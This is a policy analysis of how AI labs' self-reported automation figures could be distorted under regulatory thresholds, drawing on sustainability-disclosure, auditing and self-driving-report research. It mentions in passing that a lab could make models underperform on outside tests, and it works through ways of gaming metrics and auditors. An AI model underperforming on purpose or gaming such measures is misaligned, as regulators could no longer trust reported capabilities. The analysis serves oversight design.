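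One of their results is that the authority should inspect most often those who report no harm, and need not inspect those who admit to the worst harm, since nobody gains by a false confession. Under a trigger, a regulator should therefore look harder at the labs that report being below the threshold than at the lab with the most dramatic figure, though it might be inclined to do the opposite.

### How a trigger reverses the incentive

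That advice holds only if labs want the figure to look low. Labs are tempted to overstate a figure that serves mainly as marketing, but once a restriction depends on it, a lab near or above the threshold has a reason to understate it.

One lab may be tempted to overstate its figure while another is tempted to understate it. Suppose a restriction applies once a lab's models improve at twice their earlier pace. A lab whose true figure is 1.6 can report 1.9 to impress investors without triggering the restriction, and a lab whose true figure is 2.2 can report 1.9 to avoid it. The regulator then receives the same number from both and cannot tell which one has crossed the threshold.

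Some evidence from other industries suggests that whether companies overstate or understate their progress depends on the audience. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, a summary of research by Lyon, discusses companies that understate their environmental progress and others that exaggerate it. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate. Lyon's explanation is that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Google's two accounts of its own progress would fit this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

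This uncertainty also weakens unravelling, because an audience can assume the worst about silence only if it knows whether the company would hide a high figure or a low one. If a lab stops publishing its automation figure, an investor might suspect the figure is embarrassingly low, while a regulator might suspect it is alarmingly high.

A regulator can use this conflict by requiring a lab to give investors and officials the same figure, calculated in the same way. Overstating it would then bring the restriction closer, and understating it would disappoint investors. The two pressures are unlikely to balance exactly. A lab that expects a delay to cost it $200 million may still understate the figure and accept a little disappointment among investors.

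### Goodhart's law

Audits can catch false numbers, but not a true number that no longer measures what it used to. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose a trigger applies when AI writes more than half of a lab's merged code changes. In one month, AI writes 600 changes and people write 400, so the AI share is 60%. The lab then tells its agents to combine their changes in pairs before submitting them. AI now accounts for 300 of 700 changes, or 43%. An auditor would confirm the 43% figure because it is correct, even though the lab has written the same code and done the same research as before.

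Measures of human involvement are at least as easy to game. If a rule counts a task as automated only when no person steps in, a lab can have someone press "approve" halfway through each task. The reported automation figure then falls, although nobody supervises the work any better. This is worse than having no rule, because before the rule an intervention was a sign that a person had noticed something.

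Thresholds can still be useful despite Goodhart's law, because some measures are harder to shift without changing what they stand for. A lab can quickly regroup its code changes, but it cannot easily make its models look weaker on an outsider's tests without holding them back or training them to underperform. Using several measures also helps, because a trick that lowers one may leave another unchanged or even raise it. In the example, merging changes in pairs lowers the share counted by changes but not the share counted by lines.

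### What the theory predicts

These models can be tested against evidence from other industries. They predict that voluntary reports will contain few outright lies and many omissions, and that omissions will be most common where outsiders cannot tell what the company has measured. They also predict that the amount a company publishes will be a poor guide to its performance. Lyon and Maxwell use their model to explain why some studies find that cleaner companies disclose more while others find that they disclose less.

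Mandatory disclosure should reveal bad news that companies had withheld, but only if the rules define the terms and someone checks the reports. Otherwise companies can comply with vague statements or bury the important facts. Grossman expected very broad disclosure laws to cause the second problem, because a company that fears lawsuits will publish so much that readers can't pick out what matters.

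An audit should improve accuracy to the extent that the auditor is likely to find errors and willing to report them. Paying for an audit opinion based on little checking should barely improve accuracy. Where a rule imposes burdens on companies that cross a threshold, reported values should cluster just short of it, and audited or independently measured values should cluster less. If companies' figures proved equally accurate with and without checks, the case for costly verification of AI labs would be much weaker.

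## Studies of voluntary sustainability reports

Researchers have tested companies' voluntary reports by comparing them with records the companies did not control, such as legally required fuel filings and news coverage of accidents. Most of this work concerns pollution. It largely supports the prediction that voluntary reports contain few lies but many omissions, though some studies find that the reports are also informative.

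### Reported cuts and rising emissions

The clearest comparison comes from a US Department of Energy registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions.

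Kim and Lyon could make this comparison because federal law already required utilities to file detailed records of the fuel they burned. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release on an earlier version of the study, actual emissions had risen in 323 of the 550 reports examined (59%).

Lyon said in the release that the companies were taking advantage of lax rules, not lying. A utility could report on the whole company or on selected projects. It could measure its progress against any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or a hypothetical level of emissions.

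Suppose a utility emitted 9.0, 10.0, 9.4 and 9.2 million tons in those four years and emits 9.5 million tons now. It can truthfully report that its emissions have risen by 0.5 million tons since 1987 or that they have fallen by 0.5 million since 1988. If it estimates that it would have emitted 11 million tons without its efficiency measures, it can also truthfully report a cut of 1.5 million, or it can ignore the total and report only that a new boiler saved 0.2 million.

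The study does not show that joining the registry made companies pollute more. Participants tended to be large utilities facing growing demand, so their emissions might have risen anyway. Participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output). The evidence on who joined is less settled than the main finding. The 2007 release linked participation to high membership in environmental groups in the state, but the published paper found that pressure from such groups made participation less likely.

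### Missing bad news

Companies can also leave out events. *Sustainability reports as simulacra?* (Boiral, 2013) examined 23 reports for 2007 from energy and mining companies. All had the top grade, A or A+, under the rules of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), an organisation that sets widely used standards for sustainability reports. These rules require a report to cover both positive and negative contributions. Most reports had also been through external assurance.

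Boiral's team first searched news sites, official documents and campaign groups' publications for damaging events at the 23 companies. They kept an event only if two independent sources mentioned it and it fell under a GRI indicator. This left 116 events, which they then looked for in the companies' reports. The companies described only 10% of them clearly, did not mention 54%, and covered the rest so vaguely or partially that a reader could hardly have recognised the problem. The abstract's statement that 90% of the events "were not reported" counts these vague or partial mentions as omissions.

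The European Commission was investigating the German energy company RWE for abusing its dominant position in the gas market. RWE's report emphasised its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run the distribution networks. Shell's report omitted the French competition authority's accusation that Shell had colluded with other oil companies on the price of kerosene. BP did disclose a $12 million fine in Alaska, but in a brief passage that a reader could easily miss.

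The 54% figure applies only to Boiral's sample, which covered a single year and two industries with serious environmental problems and heavy press coverage. Some of the events were still unproven accusations, although the GRI rules called for companies to address them anyway. But the study shows that a report can have a top grade and an auditor's approval and still omit much of the bad news that outsiders already know.

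A company's statement that it follows a standard may be no more reliable. In *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn't the scandal*, Baker cites research from Vienna University in which 86% of companies said they had disclosed the main GRI workforce indicators, but only 11% met the full terms. Baker took these figures from a blog, so they deserve less weight than Boiral's.

### Totals that cover only part of a company

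Even a company that publishes its total emissions may have counted only some of them. Liesen, Hoepner and colleagues (2015), in *Does stakeholder pressure influence corporate GHG emissions reporting?*, checked the figures of 431 large companies in the European Union for the years 2005 to 2009. They called a figure complete if it passed three tests:

- It covered both the company's own emissions and those from generating the electricity it bought.
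- It covered other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide.
- It covered the whole corporate group, which in practice meant more than 90% of its activities.

The share of companies publishing a figure rose from 52% in 2005 to 71% in 2009. But only 15% of the figures published over the whole period were complete, and even in 2009 only about 23% were. In 2009, 88% of the companies that published a figure passed the first test, and about half passed each of the other two. If the results of the tests were independent, 88% × 50% × 50%, or 22%, would pass all three, which is close to the actual 23%. A few common omissions are therefore enough to make most companies' totals unfit for comparison.

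Companies in high-carbon industries and in countries with high energy taxes were more likely to publish an emissions total, but none of the outside pressures the study measured was associated with covering the whole corporate group. Liesen and colleagues suspect that some companies publish partial figures to look responsive. A more innocent explanation is that measuring every subsidiary is expensive. More profitable companies reported more completely, which fits that explanation, but the link disappeared when the researchers used cash flow instead of return on assets.

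The choice of reporting boundary can leave out almost all of a company's carbon impact. The French campaign group Réseau Action Climat (2016) put emissions from Crédit Agricole's buildings and employee commuting at only 0.4% of the bank's carbon impact. If the bank reported only those emissions and halved them, it could announce a 50% cut after reducing its overall impact by 0.2%.

Companies that follow the same standard can still report figures that aren't comparable if the standard lets each company decide what to include. Liesen and colleagues cite a study of ten car makers that all claimed to follow the GRI rules but added up their emissions in such different ways that the totals were virtually impossible to compare.

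### Different totals for different readers

A company may also give different figures to different audiences. *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome, 2016) compared the emissions totals that French listed companies published in their own reports with those they gave to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects climate data for investors. The totals in the companies' own reports were significantly lower.

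The companies explained their methods more fully where the two totals differed. Depoers and colleagues suggest that they did so to keep both figures credible. Although the gap could look like an attempt to show the public a better number, a company trying only to conceal it would be unlikely to draw attention to its methods. The totals may also have covered different activities, in which case both could be right.

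A regulator can usefully respond to such a gap by asking the lab for a reconciliation, which shows how to get from one figure to the other. Suppose a lab tells investors that AI leads 30% of its research tasks but tells a regulator that the share is 12%. If the lab can show that the whole 18-point difference comes from leaving data preparation out of the second figure, the regulator can decide which definition it needs. If the lab cannot explain the gap, at least one of the figures is unreliable.

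### Scrutiny and selective reporting

Whether companies report selectively seems to depend partly on who scrutinizes them. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It measured selective reporting as the difference between the share of a company's relevant environmental indicators for which it publishes figures and the share of its total environmental damage that the published indicators represent.

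A 2014 draft by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railway that emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. The draft subtracts the second share from the first, which gives the railway a score of 0.30. A positive score means the company has disclosed its less harmful pollutants and withheld the worse ones. A company that publishes everything or nothing scores zero.

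In the draft, the average score was −0.10. By this measure, the typical company was not selective and, if anything, disclosed its more harmful impacts first. This is evidence against the view that voluntary reports are mostly greenwash, though the score may partly reflect companies' tendency to start with greenhouse gases, which do most of the damage in some industries. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a strongly negative score, even though it has withheld nearly everything else.

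Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. A one-standard-deviation increase in environmental damage was associated with a score about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation. The relationship was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and stronger civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel argue that heavy polluters expect activists and journalists to examine their reports and fear being caught reporting selectively. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which the threat of punishment makes companies with poor reputations publish everything.

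Another possible explanation is that a few pollutants dominate the damage in dirty industries, so a company there can get a low score by publishing one or two obvious figures. The study compared companies within the same broad industry, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also relied on damage estimates that Trucost, a research firm, had modelled largely from each company's revenue in different industries.

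If scrutiny does explain the pattern, it may have limited effect on AI labs. The labs attract plenty of attention, but activists can't inspect their logs the way they can sample the water below a mine. A lab may therefore face strong pressure to publish something but little risk that anyone will discover what it left out.

### Why more disclosure can widen disagreement

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance suggest that outsiders do not agree more about a company as it publishes more. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

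They then split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency may judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. A further 38% came from scope, as when one agency counts lobbying and another does not. Only 6% came from the weights the agencies gave each topic. So agreeing on which topics matter most would have reduced the disagreement little without agreement on how to measure them.

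Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi's *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A likely reason is that raters make similar assumptions about companies that publish nothing. Suppose two analysts score labs from 0 to 100 on automation and give 50 to any lab that discloses nothing. One lab then reveals that AI writes 90% of its code and leads 10% of its research tasks. The analyst who relies on code raises the score to 90, and the one who relies on tasks lowers it to 10. Both now know more about the lab, but their scores differ by 80 points.

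Companies that disclose more may also be harder to judge for other reasons, so disclosure may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Wider disagreement isn't necessarily bad, because the earlier agreement in this example came from shared ignorance. But it would be a problem for a regulator that hoped to get a usable number just by asking labs to publish more.

### How much information voluntary reports carry

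Some studies do find that companies with better records disclose more. *Coming Clean* (2011) examined companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and found that those with better environmental performance voluntarily disclosed more about climate change. But its data came from ratings, and if raters reward companies for publishing a lot, that may explain part of the relationship.

Griffin and Lont (2011), in *The Relevance to Investors of Greenhouse Gas Emission Disclosures*, found that investors act as if they use the emissions figures that companies volunteer. This is evidence that the figures give investors new information, but it does not establish that they are accurate, since investors can also react to misleading figures.

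Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, noted evidence that companies with poor records do not simply hide bad news. They argue that what such companies disclose depends on financial materiality, or whether the information matters to the company's finances. Poor performers may therefore disclose some problems and not others.

These findings are compatible with the omissions that Boiral and Liesen found, because a company can reveal more than its dirtier rivals and still leave out a subsidiary or a lawsuit. An investor with shares in 500 companies can profit from a weak relationship between disclosure and performance because the errors partly cancel out, but a regulator deciding whether one lab has crossed a threshold has no other cases to offset an error.

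### Patterns to look for in lab reports

None of these studies can establish why a company left something out. Boiral thought the omissions were too numerous and serious to be oversights, while Marquis and Toffel accept that selective disclosure may sometimes be inadvertent because managers have limited attention. A regulator can ask for a missing figure without knowing why the lab omitted it. It would need evidence of intent only if it wanted to accuse the lab of deception.

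Regulators should first check the boundary of a lab's report. A lab that publishes an automation figure should also state what share of its research staff, computing power and models the figure covers. Based on Liesen and colleagues' three tests, regulators could ask separately whether the figure includes every research team, every kind of research work and the models the lab has not released, because a lab could answer yes to two of these questions and still leave out its most automated work.

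Changing baselines are easier to spot, because anyone can compare this year's report with last year's. When a lab changes a definition, it should publish the old measure alongside the new one for at least one period, and recalculate earlier values where its records allow. A lab may have good reasons for the change, as when Anthropic moved from counting lines of code to grading research tasks, but without this overlap readers cannot compare the new figures with the old.

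To find bad news that a report leaves out, a regulator could copy Boiral's method and list the known problems before reading the report. For a lab, the list might include security incidents, delayed releases and faults that outside evaluators found. It would probably be much shorter than the list for a mining or oil company, because outsiders can see an oil spill, but perhaps only the team running a research agent would know that it had corrupted a week of experiments. A lab's report could therefore mention every problem on the list and still omit most of what went wrong.

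A regulator could also adapt Marquis and colleagues' score. Suppose it asks a lab for ten figures and receives eight. The two missing figures are the review rate for AI-written code and the number of serious bugs that reached training runs. If the regulator considers those two figures half of what it needs to know, the lab has disclosed 0.8 of the figures but only 0.5 of the information by weight, so its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the railway's. The original study based its weights on estimates of what each pollutant costs society. Nobody has comparable estimates for unreviewed code, so a regulator would have to choose more arbitrary weights itself, preferably before it saw which figures the labs had left out.

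## Studies of mandatory disclosure and common standards

A law can require companies to report figures they would rather leave out, but not all such laws make companies use the same definition. Studies of emissions and mine safety suggest that compulsory reporting changes what companies do, even when the information was already public. California required companies to report a loosely defined figure for self-driving cars, but dropped that figure in 2026.

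### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

Emissions rise and fall for many reasons, so a fall after a new reporting law is weak evidence that the law caused it. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some companies but not to similar ones. If emissions fall by 12% at companies the law covers and by 5% at comparable companies it doesn't, the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 7 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

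The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law, but not whether they would have continued to without it. For example, the effect of a tax that hit only one group in the same year could be mistaken for an effect of disclosure.

### Emissions after compulsory reporting

In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies incorporated there to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed elsewhere in the European Union. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The researchers left out power plants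 because Britain also raised the carbon price for electricity producers in 2013.

The law revealed little new information, because large industrial sites already reported their emissions to a public EU register. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to trace each site to its owner and add up the figures. Putting the total in the annual report seems to have been enough to change behaviour.

The study by Downar and colleagues does not show that the totals in the annual reports were accurate. Its data came from the EU register, which requires outside verification, while the British law let companies choose any "robust and accepted" method. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, used voluntary disclosures and commercial estimates and put the effect of the same law at about 16%, twice what Downar and colleagues found. Their sample also differed, so the data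 may not explain the whole gap, but a regulator should be wary of judging a rule by numbers that the regulated companies calculated themselves.

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has much tighter definitions than the voluntary registry that Kim and Lyon studied. It generally covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes how they measure. A facility can't choose a flattering baseline or report only its best project, as utilities could in the registry. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that after the EPA published the first data, emissions at US facilities fell by 7.9% relative to facilities in Canada, which already had a reporting programme.

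Facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the results until January 2012, so Tomar could separate the effect of measurement from the effect of publication. Emissions did not change significantly while facilities reported only to the EPA. This result is weaker than the main one, because few facilities had disclosed their emissions before 2010 and Tomar had to estimate those earlier figures. If the same result holds for AI labs, giving a regulator sensitive figures in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would inform the regulator but might not change what the labs do.

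Publication seems to have worked partly through benchmarking, in which managers compare their own facility with its peers. A cement maker who knows roughly how much a local rival produces can work out from the published data which of them burns more fuel per tonne. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries shrank by 20–31%, and facilities that were more carbon-intensive than their peers in the data later made larger cuts. That link appeared only when Tomar used data that were public at the time, which suggests that managers were responding to the publication itself. Fear of future laws may have added to the effect, since facilities cut more where their senators favoured action on climate change.

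Benchmarking depends on a common definition. A law that required every company to report without one would have produced thousands of numbers that managers could not compare with their own.

For AI labs, however, benchmarking could be harmful. A factory that learns it pollutes more than its rivals has a reason to pollute less, but a lab where AI leads 20% of research tasks has a reason to automate faster if it learns that a rival's figure is 40%. Publishing each lab's figure could therefore speed up the automation that worries governments. Figures on serious defects in AI-written code seem safer to publish lab by lab, because they give a lab that is behind a reason to reduce its defects, although it might underreport them instead.

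### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published the same records elsewhere.

In a 2017 study, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners were not registered. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises the results for 151 registered owners. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell.

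The fall in citations makes the fall in injuries more credible, because government inspectors issue citations, while mine operators report injuries themselves and could simply be reporting fewer. The loss of productivity also suggests that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would hardly reduce output. An earlier version of the study described the productivity evidence as only "suggestive".

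Investors also appear to have paid attention. Another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face an immediate threat.

Where a figure appears can therefore matter as much as whether it is public. Labs already publish some of their most useful numbers in footnotes and technical posts. Requiring labs to put those numbers in a document that directors sign and investors read might have an effect, even without any new measurements.

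### Activity outside the boundary

A rule that covers only some activities gives companies a reason to move work to the ones it doesn't cover. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, looked for this shift among US power plants, which had emissions data from before and after the federal disclosure programme began. Plants in the programme reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% compared with plants outside it. But many companies owned plants of both kinds, and the researchers found no fall in these companies' overall emission rates.

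Emission rates at the same owners' exempt plants rose by 25% or 56%, depending on the statistical model, compared with exempt plants whose owners had no plants in the programme. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies shifted emissions to plants that did not have to report.

The evidence that owners treated covered and exempt plants differently is stronger than the evidence that their total emissions did not fall. Exempt plants are mostly small. Suppose a covered plant emits a million tonnes a year and cuts that by 7%, or 70,000 tonnes. An exempt plant that emits 10,000 tonnes and becomes 56% dirtier adds only 5,600 tonnes, so more than 12 such plants would have to do the same to cancel out the cut. The average company in the study owned about five plants, about four of them covered. The company-level result also rests on a small comparison group, because 93% of the observations came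 from companies with at least one covered plant.

Other studies disagree about how much activity moves. Tomar tested whether factories had sent production abroad and found evidence against it, because the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move. However, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the US programme improved their carbon intensity more than other companies but did not reduce their total emissions by more. Dai, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Outsourcing Climate Change*, found that when US companies import more, their own emissions fall and their suppliers' emissions rise. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, including from the use of its products, average 11.4 times those from its own operations and purchased energy.

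An AI lab could move its research more easily than a power company can move a boiler. Suppose a trigger applies when AI leads more than half of a lab's research tasks, and AI leads 550 of the lab's 1,000 monthly tasks, or 55%. If the lab hands 200 of the AI-led tasks to a contractor, its own figure falls to 350 out of 800, or 44%, although AI still leads 550 of the same 1,000 tasks. The lab could get the same result by moving the tasks to a foreign subsidiary or reclassifying them as product development. A regulator could guard against this by asking for one figure that covers the whole corporate group and its contractors, and a list of what moved in or out since the last report.

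### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every "disengagement". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published the reports each year, along with the miles each company drove. The rule applied to every company with a testing permit and used a single legal definition, yet the companies' figures were not comparable.

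The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode when the technology had failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The second condition required somebody to judge what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. For example, when a driver braked because a cyclist wobbled near the car, the company did not have to report the event if it decided that the car would have slowed down by itself.

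Apple's figures for 2018 show how much depended on this judgement. For the full year, it reported a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. But Apple told the state that it had changed its method mid-year and now counted only events that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. On that basis, its cars went about 2,000 miles between disengagements. Better software may explain some of this 1,800-fold difference, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

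Driving conditions varied too. A car on an empty suburban road meets fewer problems than one in central San Francisco. Companies had to report the type of road and the cause of each disengagement, but a simple ratio of miles to disengagements leaves out both. The ratio also makes careful companies look worse, because cautious drivers take over early and often. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which a safety regulator should not encourage.

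Journalists nevertheless used the ratio to rank companies. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with about 13,200. Baidu drove only 108,300 miles in California and reported six disengagements, while Waymo drove about 1.45 million miles. With so few events, Baidu's true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its lead might have been luck even if both companies counted disengagements the same way. In 2020, Waymo and its rival Cruise said publicly that the ratio was a poor guide to how well a car drives.

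The DMV eventually agreed, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's new 2026 rules says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the legal text. In a press release about the last full year of reports, California DMV (2026) gave another description of disengagements, as takeovers caused by technical failure "or other concerns". Given these inconsistent descriptions, it is unsurprising that companies counted disengagements differently.

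The new rules, which took effect on 28 April 2026, replace disengagements with a narrower count of cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. Manufacturers had argued for this measure because it spares them from reporting routine takeovers. The new count still requires judgement, and it may miss cases where the system worked as designed but made a bad decision.

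The state no longer relies on that one number. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must now submit, including collisions, hard braking, miles driven and, for driverless cars, cases where the vehicle became stuck. Companies report most of this monthly during testing and quarterly once their cars are in regular service. Monthly reports began in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the new figures are more comparable. Hard braking is a promising addition because sensors can record it without anyone judging what might have happened.

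The closest equivalent in an AI lab is a person stepping in to correct an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat such interventions differently when they calculate success rates. A law that required labs to report "human interventions" without specifying whether approvals, clarifications and corrections all count would probably repeat California's mistake. A regulator could pair the reported figure with counts of events that a lab's systems log automatically, such as code changes that staff later reversed or training runs they stopped early.

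### Sustainability standards in 2026

Common definitions take a long time to develop. The main international rules on sustainability reporting come from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the foundation behind international accounting standards set up in 2021. The board publishes a draft, collects comments from companies, investors and others, then votes on a final text. It issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on general sustainability reporting and one on climate. The climate standard takes most of its method for measuring emissions from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which dates from 2001. The board could therefore build on more than twenty years of measurement practice, while AI labs have been publishing most of their automation figures for less than two years.

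The ISSB cannot compel anyone to use its standards. Governments decide whether to adopt them, and by mid-2025 more than 30 jurisdictions had done so or were preparing to. The board also revises the standards as problems appear, and in December 2025 it relaxed some of the requirements for reporting emissions.

The European Union wrote its own, broader rules. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies, and the detailed standards under it contained more than 1,000 items. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting back the directive, arguing that the paperwork was making European companies less competitive. That December, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The EU's technical advisers also proposed dropping 61% of the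 mandatory items.

California's SB 253, by contrast, requires companies to publish their emissions if they do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The first reports are due on 10 August 2026 and cover companies' own operations and purchased energy. Companies must add supply-chain emissions in 2027. Because the law depends on where a company does business, a company that moves a factory to Nevada must still report the factory's emissions. A rule on AI labs could use the same approach to cover research that a lab carries out abroad.

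In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for most facilities, saying that this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion and that the programme did nothing material to improve health or the environment. Tomar's finding of a 7.9% reduction in emissions is evidence against the second claim, though Bauckloh and colleagues' finding on total emissions gives it some support.

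The evidence on costs is also mixed. The British law had no measurable effect on profit margins, but the mining provision reduced productivity. In the EU, much of the objection was to the number of items and the burden on smaller companies. Neither need be a problem if a rule requires only ten or twenty figures from a handful of very large labs. Reporting would take a lab little staff time, since it could calculate many of the figures from logs it already keeps. Any help that the published figures gave its competitors would be a more serious disadvantage.

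## Experiments and cross-checks on auditors and self-reported data

A company can report a false number even when the definition is precise, so regulators often rely on auditors. Researchers have repeated auditors' measurements to test how truthful their reports are, and have checked companies' own figures against satellite data and payroll records.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But taking all the required measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480)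 for an audit, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

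- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

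Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system, which showed how accurate ordinary audits were. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If companies had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

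The table shows the results for all pollutants, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Its auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just inside the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

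In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Some of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

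Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator used penalties probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

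### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed. Every plant in the new system got the first three changes at once, and the fourth a year later.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Something else may have changed between the two years, though the rise came exactly when the new pay began. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this second finding tentative.

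"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" reports no result that isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. It argues that each part of the reform depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the plant. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with occasional back-checks. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that a regulator who copied only the central fund should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

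The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Something similar may have happened in China, where firms assigned to cities operate the air monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, found that air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitors. Although cities could not choose the firm, they could still give it other business. An AI lab's assigned auditor could face the same temptation if it also sold the lab consulting or testing.

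### Chinese power plants and satellite data

Automatic monitors take readings without an auditor, but the company may still control the monitors. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. In most regions the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, but in populous and heavily polluted "key regions" it fell to 50. Monitors in the plants' chimneys sent hourly readings to a public website.

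Karplus, Zhang and Almond (*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, 2018) compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. They used 35 plants with few other power plants nearby, so the satellite data would mostly reflect each plant's own emissions. The percentages in the table are approximate because the researchers estimated the changes in logarithms.

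| Region | New limit | Change according to plants' monitors | Change according to satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 mg/m³ | −33% | −21% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | −51% | about 0% |

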